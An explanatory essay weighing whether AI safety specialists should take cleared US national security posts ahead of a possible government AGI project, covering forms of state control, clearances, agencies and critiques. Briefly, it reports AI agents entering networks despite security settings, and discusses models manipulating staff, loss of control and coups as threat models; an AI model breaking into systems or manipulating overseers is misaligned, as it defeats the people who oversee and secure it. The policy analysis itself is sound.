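# Placing AI safety experts in national security posts before a government AGI project begins

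## What a government AGI project and a cleared post are

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI can take jobs in the American agencies that handle defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons. Some people urge them to do so now, because they expect the government to eventually take over the most advanced AI development and to rely at first on people who already have security clearances. Others think that the government won't take over, that preparing for a takeover makes one more likely, or that experts can keep their present jobs until the government asks for their help. A researcher who takes a cleared post must go through a long vetting process and accept limits on what they may publish, and the takeover that would justify doing so may never happen.

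Recruiters already offer such posts for other reasons. In June 2026, Horizon released a guide for applicants, *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, alongside its new fellowship, which moves technical and policy specialists into federal offices. Horizon argued that the following six months might be among the best times to try public service because of a shortage of staff who understand AI security. A specialist can therefore accept such a post without expecting a state takeover.

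Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It fails, for example, when an AI agent breaks into a network its developer had closed to it. The business magazine Inc. Russia, summarizing an October 2026 report from the news site The Information, wrote that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had entered outside and internal systems despite their security settings. A safety specialist is someone with working technical or policy knowledge of alignment and of severe risks from advanced AI.

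Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses them. American officials now use "Super Intelligence" more broadly. President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House), replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in official use. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now. An office with "Super Intelligence" in its name therefore deals with AI of every kind, including the kinds already in everyday use.

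The national security state consists of the defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies, their laboratories, and the contractors that do classified work for them. In a government AGI project, the state owns, runs or directs an effort to build AGI, either in its own facilities or through companies.

### Forms of state control

Governments can control AI development to very different degrees, and how much control they take largely determines who employs the researchers. The lightest form is voluntary testing, in which developers let officials examine a model before release but remain free to decline. The people who build the models still work for companies, and only the testers work for the state. The United States had this arrangement under President Biden, whose administration ran the tests through a civilian standards body, according to two former national security officials, Nguyen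 and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered a new voluntary framework by signing Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he asked developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Outsiders know little about the tests because the administration finalized its framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

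Contracts go a step further, with the government paying for access to a company's models or for versions adapted to its needs. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Here too, the people who build the models work for the company, though those who maintain a model on a classified network will generally need clearances.

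A large customer can also use a contract to press for control. In the main American example, which Nguyen and Horowitz discuss, Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted the model for "all lawful purposes," labeled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The dispute concerned the use of a finished model and gave officials no say over what Anthropic would train next.

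Soft nationalization is state control of private AI developers through contracts, security rules and legal powers, without ownership. Officials might station government liaisons inside a company, approve large training runs, appoint a board member, or decide which employees may handle a model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). Researchers would keep their employer, but the state could decide who does the most sensitive work and what they may tell outsiders, so an alignment researcher might need a security clearance to continue in her current job.

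No sharp line separates soft nationalization from ordinary regulation, and the United States has already used one of the legal powers in question. Horizon noted that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. Inc. Russia identified the model as Anthropic's Fable and reported that the company temporarily closed access to it. The measure was strong but narrow, because it governed who could use the model and left the company in charge of development.

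In a directed consortium, the state would have companies pool their researchers and computing power under one body. The nearest public description comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described several possible futures for the control of advanced AI to his staff in October 2026. In one of them, according to Inc. Russia, the large laboratories merge into a single organization or work under it, and the organization supplies models to its member countries. Altman credited the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had compared it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states fund together. A consortium directed by Washington would instead answer to one government. The consortium's researchers might stay on their companies' payrolls and work on loan, or move to the joint body, which would then set their pay and could dismiss them.

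The form with the most government control is a single state-run project. People often use the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program of the 1940s, as the model. Even in such a project, many researchers might not be civil servants. Horizon points out that the Energy Department's national laboratories, for example, are closely tied to the department but operate independently. Most of their scientists work for the contractor that manages the site.

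State ownership of AI companies has advocates and opponents, and neither camp fully aligns with the defense agencies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), addressed to the American left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for seizing the companies outright. Part of his complaint is that the industry is "embedding itself within the Security State", and the public ownership he wants need not mean a project under military or intelligence command. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, and that the United States should reject them. Both writers discuss what the government should do, so they offer little help in predicting what it will do.

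A directed consortium and a single state-run program would both be government AGI projects. Soft nationalization becomes one when officials direct what the companies build. Voluntary testing and contracts for existing models do not count as one, and most of what the United States did in 2026 was one or the other of these.

### How a clearance works

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. People cannot apply for one on their own. An agency, or a contractor with classified work, must have a post that requires access and sponsor the candidate for it. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the higher levels, interview the candidate and people who know them. An official called an adjudicator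 then weighs the findings against written guidelines and grants or refuses eligibility. Most agencies use Secret and Top Secret clearances, while the Energy Department has its own L and Q clearances for nuclear matters. Agencies keep some intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), in separate compartments, and each compartment needs its own approval. Even a person with the right clearance sees only what their duties require, a rule known as "need to know".

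Because access also depends on need to know, a Top Secret clearance would not by itself admit a specialist to a secret AGI program. The program's managers would still have to decide that they wanted that person. Taking a cleared post early gets the slow vetting done beforehand and may also bring the specialist to the managers' attention. Access ends when the holder leaves the job, so a specialist who serves two years and returns to a university cannot keep reading classified material there without a new sponsor.

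### The agencies

Responsibility for AI is spread across many offices. Five of them matter most here, and Horizon described their roles as of June 2026:

- The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, buys AI for the armed forces, funds a great deal of research and writes the military's rules on autonomous weapons.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of that department, gathers signals intelligence and secures classified networks; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June executive order, and its AI Security Center works with companies to protect their models from theft and copying.
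- The Director of National Intelligence leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI.
- The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, including three nuclear weapons laboratories and several of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and runs the Genesis Mission, a program of AI for science.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

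CAISI is outside the national security state, and its position has weakened. Officials have renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of November 8, 2026, carried by ABC News, described an office with $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent publications of its own. Two former officials told the reporter that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some technical work continues. Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry test it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

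Horizon also cited reports that some model testing might move from CAISI to the NSA, a shift that OpenAI and others opposed. If the NSA takes over those tests, safety specialists will need clearances to do testing for the government that a civilian office has handled until now.

A new coordinating group, the "Super Intelligence Force", sits above the agencies. Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it on October 4, 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Gulf News listed three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office, and quoted Trump as saying that the group would coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with companies and the public. Its remit is wide, but Trump did not describe it as a program to build anything.

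Agencies' roles in AI policy change quickly, which matters to anyone choosing an agency now with a later project in mind. The Treasury had very little part in AI policy at the start of 2026. Horizon observed that by June it was helping to lead work on the classified test that determines which models the government treats as most capable in cyber operations.

### The 2026 memorandum on AI in national security

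The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, is the main public statement of what the security agencies are to do with AI. It replaced NSM-25, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued in October 2024.

Trump's main instruction is to adopt commercial models faster. He gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the other intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that staff can quickly get the most advanced models from several vendors. Agencies must also ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter a system on which American forces depend. They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly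 violate the policy. Other provisions cover testing and controllability, the Energy Department's role, faster hiring of technical staff and a reserve of outside experts.

The White House and its critics disagree about how much of this is new. In a fact sheet, the White House said that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, found more continuity than change aside from the rhetoric, particularly in the rule that human commanders are accountable for the use of AI. In his article with Nguyen, he doubts whether this administration will follow the text.

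In NSPM-11, Trump neither orders the government to build AGI nor uses the term. Under the memorandum's one passage on in-house development, agencies "may" develop AI internally where security or mission limits make a commercial product unsuitable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads the whole memorandum as a response to the government's dependence on AI companies. In his account, the government is a very large customer for a technology it did not design and cannot replicate, so it uses contracts and partnerships to gain influence over the companies that can build it.

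Two provisions leave more room for a future AGI project. Trump asked for a plan within 90 days, which should include new high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The White House fact sheet describes these as places to run such systems. Training them is a different task, although some of the same hardware could do both. He also ordered a classified annex by the same deadline. The public cannot read it, so readers can confirm only that the published text contains no order to build AGI.

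## The case for taking cleared posts before a project starts

People who urge specialists to take cleared posts now think that anyone who waits for an order to build AGI will apply too late. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. The state will take control of the most advanced AI development, either in its own facilities or through the companies.
2. It will take control suddenly, after a long period in which it does little.
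3. The project's first leaders will choose its staff, goals and safeguards, and later arrivals will find those choices hard to change.
4. Only people with clearances will be in the room when the leaders choose.
5. A specialist needs longer to get a clearance and earn colleagues' trust than the government will need to launch the project.
6. So specialists who want a say in the project must enter government now.

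The conclusion depends on every step before it. If the state took control gradually, specialists could join as its role grew. If leaders could easily change course, latecomers could repair early mistakes. If managers could vet a new recruit in a few weeks, nobody would need to apply years ahead. Most of the published support comes from people who wrote about the project itself and said little about careers.

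### Why the state would step in, and how fast

The best-known forecast of a government AGI project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thinks superintelligence could decide a war between major powers, so officials will treat it much like nuclear weapons once they understand what it can do. He argues that companies can't protect such a system from foreign spies, and that competition would push them to continue despite safety problems that might call for a delay. He also doubts that officials would let a chief executive command what would effectively be the country's most powerful weapon. He calls the project inevitable and describes his main claim as a prediction, though he also prefers a project to the alternatives.

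Aschenbrenner thinks the government could run an AGI project without seizing the companies. The Pentagon might work with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the laboratories, cloud providers and government might form a joint venture. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily into a directed consortium, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Most of the scientists would come from today's companies.

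Aschenbrenner bases his case for a sudden government response on the Covid pandemic. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of national income. Aschenbrenner expects a similarly sudden response to AI after a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or after officials discover how far Chinese spies have penetrated the laboratories. By his dates, officials would start asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI around 2026 or 2027, and the project would get under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. A specialist who applied for a clearance when officials first raised the question might have a year or two before the project began, and possibly much less.

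The pandemic is better evidence that the government can spend quickly than that it can build quickly. Congress can send out money within weeks, but a secret research organization needs sites, managers and vetted staff. Aschenbrenner's other main comparison, the atomic bomb, moved more slowly. By his account, Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, officials formed a committee and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. If an AGI project developed at that pace, a specialist could wait for the first official committee and still have about two years to get in, provided the committee's existence was public.

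In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (report quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Congress was free to ignore the advice, so the recommendation is weak evidence that a project will happen. It is better evidence of what a project's founders might want. The commission's stated aim was speed, and a project with that aim would give its staff little reason to stop and examine a model that behaved strangely.

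Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, are less certain than Aschenbrenner that the government will start a project, but like him they expect that any start would be sudden. They think officials would recognize the need "abruptly" and wish they had planned earlier. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, former special forces operators, data center builders, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the leading laboratories. Most of the people they quote are anonymous, and they blacked out many passages for security reasons, so readers have to take some of their most striking claims on trust.

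### Why early choices would last

The strongest evidence that a project's first decisions would be hard to reverse concerns its buildings. Harris and Harris explain that spies can pick up the electromagnetic signals that leak from computers. To prevent this, designers must leave space between the servers and the walls, which changes the layout of the whole site. Replacing the Chinese-made parts in American data centers would take years. Other weaknesses would be easier to fix later. One special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion data center. The center's security lead told Harris and Harris that it would need at least six months to get back online. But cheap additions could block some versions of the attack, according to a special forces operator.

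The authors give no comparable evidence for their argument about oversight. They expect AI systems to do most AI research soon, which could leave a very small group directing a project's most advanced work. That group might then use the systems to deceive or get around anyone who tried to restrain it. The authors therefore want major decisions to require approval from several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as security or control of the AI, and they want these checks in place well before the project needs them. Congress can usually correct a bad rule at an ordinary agency a few years later, but if the authors are right, it might not be able to do so for this kind of project.

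A project's founding goals could have a similar effect. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a project is likely or desirable, says its leaders should keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep the option of abandoning the race if they can't build AGI safely, and plan from the start for what the country will do once AGI exists. The option of stopping is hard to reconcile with the commission's call to race. If Congress had told the leaders to be the first to build AGI, they would probably keep that option open only if someone had persuaded the founders to write it into the project's rules. Supporters of early placement want specialists to influence this kind of decision.

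### Who would be in the room

In another chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that protecting AGI from a determined foreign state would require research staff to hold clearances, undergo extreme vetting, work in rooms built for classified intelligence, and accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Managers would also share information strictly on a need-to-know basis. He estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one algorithmic breakthrough.

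Harris and Harris give reasons for such strict rules. Researchers at the laboratories told them that a single algorithmic idea might let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model. He said managers knew about the flaws for months without fixing them. Harris and Harris also report that Chinese intelligence pressures researchers through their relatives and property in China. From interviews like these, they conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

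The proposed personnel rules would exclude some of the people a project most needs. Investigators would examine where a researcher's family lives and where the researcher has traveled, monitor communications, and sometimes inspect personal phones and laptops. A senior researcher at one laboratory said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, many capable researchers would struggle to pass. Alignment specialists who already held clearances would then be scarce and more valuable to the project's managers, which strengthens the case for placing them early.

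These writers support the claim that almost everyone on the project would have to pass some form of vetting. Supporters of early placement need the narrower claim that managers would fill the important posts with people who had already passed. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner instead imagines that researchers from today's small AI community will "get the call" and move together to a secure facility. In that case, vetting would come after selection, and an alignment researcher at a leading laboratory might have a better chance of joining than one who had left for the Pentagon.

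Harris and Harris also weaken the claim about timing. They agree with national security officials who told them that the ordinary process for Top Secret clearances is too slow and overlooks useful information. To fix this, they want private companies to carry out background checks, which they expect to be faster and more thorough, and they suggest that the president could order access to be linked to those checks. They would also expand a program through which the national laboratories hire foreign scientists. If a president adopted these ideas, an ordinary clearance would give its holder much less of a head start.

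Faster vetting wouldn't help a newcomer earn trust. A specialist who had spent three years in an agency would know which officials make decisions, how to write for them and whose objections matter. She might also know the person the president chose to run the project. These relationships are probably the strongest remaining reason to enter early, but their value depends on whether the project's leaders recruit from her agency.

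### The advice to enter early

Neither Aschenbrenner, in his chapter on the project, nor Hastings-Woodhouse tells safety specialists to take government posts in advance. Aschenbrenner comes close when he argues for starting the project earlier, because officials will need a couple of years to improve security, prepare themselves and merge rival laboratories into one that works. He also complains that hardly anyone has thought about how to organize the project or check its power. A specialist could address this by publishing a design from a university, without a clearance.

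Hastings-Woodhouse would bring in much of the necessary expertise after the project began. For its oversight board, she suggests candidates from CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing center, and from independent groups that study dangerous AI behavior, including METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. She values their independence from the AI companies, many of whose staff might already have joined the project. She wants the government to start some work beforehand, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities, but would give that work to CAISI. Her plan therefore gives specialists more reason to join CAISI early than to join an intelligence agency.

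80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers aimed at the world's most pressing problems, recommends considering national security work in its career review *AI safety in national security*. The review reasons that some of the most consequential and dangerous uses of AI are in autonomous weapons, cyber operations and the intelligence analysis behind decisions to use force. It also argues that defense spending influences what AI companies build, so officials who understand the risks can press for particular safety features, and that the American government has the resources to defend against other people's misuse of AI. Few people in the field know the full range of risks, so one more official who does could make a noticeable difference.

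These reasons would hold even if no government AGI project ever began. A specialist persuaded by them might look for a post close to purchasing or testing, where officials already deal with the companies. One who expects a government takeover would instead have to guess which office will run the project and try to get known there. The two aims could lead to different agencies, and choosing a post for its value in a future project might mean giving up influence over the systems the armed forces are buying now.

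80,000 Hours also has serious reservations. Entry is slow, much of the work is classified, and staff could do real harm, for instance by making a dangerous use of AI look more legitimate. A specialist may have no colleagues whose main concern is AI safety. Most of the jobs require American citizenship and living near Washington or an agency's regional office, and they suit people who are comfortable working with the military and serving American interests in particular. Many of the posts need less technical skill than applicants might expect. Clear writing, social skills and the ability to brief busy people often matter more, so an excellent alignment researcher may be a poor candidate.

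Entry to cleared posts can be slow, which is a reason for AI safety experts to take them before a project starts. But their influence is less certain because they may be isolated. A lone specialist in a large agency might learn how it works and earn some trust, but would have few allies if a project began and its leaders wanted to ignore a safety problem.

### What specialists would do inside

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines the kind of decision for which a specialist might matter most. A project's alignment measurements have become ambiguous, and the staff can't tell whether the next model would be dangerous. A three-month delay would give them time to find out, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks regulators couldn't write rules in advance for a choice like this, so the result would depend on the judgment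 of the people present. If he is right, publishing good advice beforehand would be a poor substitute for having a specialist there.

Harris and Harris propose a specific post for such a person, a kind of ombudsman for AI control, which a former senior intelligence executive suggested to them. They conclude that a project needs at least one full-time expert in the role, who would report directly to the project's leaders and have some authority over what the staff build and use. They worry that managers under pressure will hide a warning sign with a superficial fix. They also want the leaders to hear from alignment researchers without company executives filtering what they say. They drew on the views of twelve current or former laboratory researchers, whose typical estimates of the chance of losing control of superintelligence ran from 10 to 80 percent.

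The most detailed account of the work comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and then proposed seven safety features for a project.

| Safety feature | What the staff would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous capabilities quickly to the leaders, and bring technical disagreements to people who must resolve them |
| Pause protocols | Define which risks are unacceptable, build tests for them and stop training when a model crosses the line |
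| Board oversight | Judge the evidence that a model is safe and vote on whether work may continue |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the project's safety methods and, in a separate team, estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage |
| Geopolitics division | Track Chinese progress and plan for crises, such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup within the project |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty that limits AI |
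| Automated research plan | Decide how much research AI systems may do and how far they may speed it up |

Some of this work would need less secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse would put the verification team outside the core project, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department nuclear weapons laboratory. Team members could have lower clearances and work with foreign partners. A verification specialist therefore has less reason to seek the highest clearance years before the project starts than someone who hopes to study its most advanced models.

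The pause rules would give the most power to people without rank. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by going to a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. She recognizes that a saboteur could abuse the rule. Staff could instead submit urgent requests to the audit or risk teams, though this would be slower in an emergency.

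Technical staff would also have to make a safety case to the board, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. They might do so before training a model, after its main training, before internal use and before giving it access to more systems. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse, who published these proposals in 2025, admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than that year's, and that applying her rules strictly would delay AGI. Leaders who had promised to win a race would have a strong motive to weaken the rules.

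A specialist in a cleared post could run the tests, write the safety cases or ask for a pause, but could not create most of these powers alone. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its legal authority, and suggests that the president nominate its members and the Senate confirm them, as they do for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. She contrasts her proposal with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on nuclear energy and the use of the atomic bomb. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Many other Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the four about using the bomb on Japan and protested in reports and petitions. Her plan would therefore give technical experts binding votes.

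## The objection that early placement assumes and hastens security-led development

Plans for a project's boards, audits and pause rules start from a government decision to build AGI. Some critics say this treats a political choice as though officials had already made it. Others say that experts who join the security agencies help bring that choice about. The second objection has full force only if the outcome is still open, because if a project were certain, recruits might hasten it but couldn't make it more likely.

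Nearly all the published criticism concerns the project itself or the race with China, not whether a specialist should take a job at the Pentagon or the NSA. An argument against racing isn't necessarily an argument against placing one more safety expert in an agency.

### Treating a project as settled

Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, reject three arguments for expecting all Western AGI development to end up in a single project.

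One argument is that training will become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. The researchers reply that rising costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If a model costs $100 billion to train and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers could split the market and both profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

Another argument is that the leading developer will automate its research and get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. The researchers think officials could prevent this, for example by requiring the leader to sell rivals access to models nearly as good as its best.

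The last argument is that the government will step in for national security reasons. Critics agree that it will probably want a large role, but point out that defense contracts and partnerships would give it that role without a merger.

These replies work better against a merger than against a government AGI project, because officials could direct what several companies build without merging them. The heavy involvement that Forethought expects might grow into that kind of direction. Poneman (2024), a former deputy secretary of energy, argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that governments have lost the chance to monopolize AI as they once monopolized the atomic bomb. His argument has the same limit, since a government that can't monopolize a technology can still run the most advanced program.

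The atomic bomb program may also be a poor guide to how a state would organize such work. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay on the policy blog Hyperdimensional, doubts that a program to make a handful of bombs is a good template for building AGI. It grants that Aschenbrenner's parallel is stronger on the cost of the data centers, which could run from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Officials have also disagreed about what winning an AI race would mean. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Trump advisers Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, who defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. An administration with Sacks's aim would want companies to sell their products as widely as possible, which a secret state program might make harder. Both men spoke before Trump brought the term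 "Super Intelligence" into official use, so their views may no longer represent the administration's.

Supporters of early placement can reasonably reply that people can prepare for an event without believing it will happen. A specialist who puts the chance of a project at one in five might still find that a cleared post is her best option, as long as she also considers what the post would be worth if no project began. But this reply weakens the supporters' case for urgency, which relied on the claim that a project was bound to happen.

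Even someone who is certain that the state will take over AI development might not conclude that specialists should join it. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a LessWrong essay, assumes that state control is coming and recommends publishing alignment methods, including the code and tests, before classified programs become too entrenched to constrain. It argues that these methods reduce everyone's risk of losing control of AI and do little to help a rival build a stronger model, though it concedes that some methods also help with the latter. A specialist who accepted this argument would probably want a job that let her publish, which many posts that require a security clearance would not.

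### How claims about survival change politics

The idea that talking about a project could help to create one comes from securitization theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out at length in a 1998 book. They describe how an issue moves from ordinary politics into the realm of national security:

1. A speaker with some authority on the issue, such as a president or a general, says that it threatens survival.
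2. The speaker names what is in danger. This is usually the state, but it can be a way of life or all of humanity.
3. The audience whose consent the speaker needs accepts the claim.
4. The government then takes exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or war, which the audience would normally have rejected.

The third step is decisive because the size of a danger affects how easily a speaker can persuade people but doesn't determine how they will respond. Road accidents kill far more Americans each year than the attacks of September 11, 2001 did, yet only the attacks led to mass surveillance and two wars.

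Some of Aschenbrenner's critics have applied the theory to Situational Awareness. He describes superintelligence as a national security contest that the United States must win, with China as the main threat. By one count he mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. The critics argue that his forecast is really an attempt to persuade, and that officials who accept it will start the race he predicts. They also think a project would be unlikely without such persuasion, because it would cost so much that a government would pay for it only if it believed the nation's survival was at stake.

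Aschenbrenner held no office, so he was a weak speaker in the theory's terms. The commission that urged Congress to fund a race to AGI had more standing. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only in the passages that recommend the program, so it offers no real evidence for his claim. Much of official Washington has since begun to speak of a race. But Trump's published memorandum on AI in national security doesn't order anyone to build AGI, so the fourth step has not followed, at least in public.

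The critics also rely on the political scientist Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis examined ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity. His cases included nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that the attempts failed when the great powers couldn't agree to put the common danger ahead of their own security. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union wouldn't give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and the plan collapsed. Some attempts partly succeeded, such as those to protect the ozone layer and limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

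The way leaders describe a danger may matter less than this suggests. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a calculation that would lead a state to risk humanity's survival even if it fully understood the danger. Suppose American leaders think that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it and then either lose control or dominate the United States. If they consider these outcomes equally bad, they will choose the 10 percent risk. Describing the threat differently wouldn't change their choice, but evidence that China was holding back might.

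For a specialist considering a government job, the theory applies mainly to what she says, since joining an agency doesn't itself declare a threat. She would contribute to securitization if she told her superiors that China was close to AGI and that their own country's survival depended on building it first. She could also tell them that the AI itself was the threat, which might make them more willing to restrain it.

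### How recruits could hasten a project

Recruits could speed up a project in four ways, and tens of people would matter much more in some of them than in others.

Placing safety experts in government early could hasten a security-led AGI project, but probably only slightly. Few officials understand the most advanced models, and a minister or general might hesitate to start a program that nobody on the staff could evaluate. Some alignment work also makes models more useful, both commercially and as weapons, because they follow instructions more reliably. But a project would mainly need the AI companies' own researchers, models and computing power, and tens of safety specialists in government offices could supply very little of this. Agencies are also moving ahead without these specialists, as the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies show.

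They would also lend a project credibility. Officials could point to respected safety experts when Congress or the public asked whether the project was safe, even if the experts had no power to stop anything. This effect depends more on reputation than on numbers, because one famous researcher on an advisory board might change several votes, while even twenty unknown analysts would reassure nobody outside their agency. It would be slight for a typical group of early-career recruits, but for a few prominent experts it could be the largest of the four effects. They could limit it by agreeing in advance on what they would need to see before supporting a project in public.

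A safety expert who has spent years getting vetted and learning how an agency works will find those years more valuable if a government AGI project goes ahead, and may therefore judge the case for it too favorably. A much larger number of officials and contractors may have the same bias, because they would gain budgets and promotions. Tens of safety experts would add little to the pressure for the project unless they ran the office that wrote the proposal.

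Finally, recruitment could remove critics from public debate. An official with a clearance can't publish freely, and her former colleagues may never learn what she objected to. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites the atomic bomb as a warning, arguing that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent and that fear of a German bomb justified their continued work after that threat had largely faded. Some of them spoke up later, after the United States had used two atomic bombs on Japan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), scientists who had built the first bombs founded the organization in November 1945.

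The field of AI safety is small, so losing tens of its people could be noticeable. The effect on public debate depends on who leaves. An academic who regularly testifies before Congress would leave a gap, but an engineer at an AI company who has never spoken in public could join the NSA without weakening the debate.

Supporters' best answer to the worry about silenced critics is that insiders can also argue against a project. Many of the Manhattan Project scientists who protested did so in 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready and officials had little reason to listen. A specialist who joins an agency before any project exists could raise objections while officials are still deciding whether to start. Her advice would reach people who might never read a critical essay. But she would give it in private, so if her superiors ignored it, the public wouldn't know that the government's own expert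 had warned against the plan.

### Why an earlier project might do harm

Hastening a government AGI project matters only if the project would be worse than the alternative. Katzke and Futerman make the most systematic case that it would be. People who favor a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions, if true, would make a race extremely dangerous.

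The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have a reason to attack American data centers before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to race either. It might not notice the project, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Or it might expect to win the race itself, in which case the two sides would be so close that neither could slow down for safety without risking defeat. Better security would stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the project's work, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

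A project could also lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very sudden leap in ability would give one state a decisive advantage, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. Such a leap would leave its developers very little time to find new ways of controlling the system. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

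They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state should then hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The scores are only illustrative, and a government that was confident of winning safely would choose different ones. But the example shows how much harm a false belief about China could do, since it could lead two countries to race when both would rather hold back.

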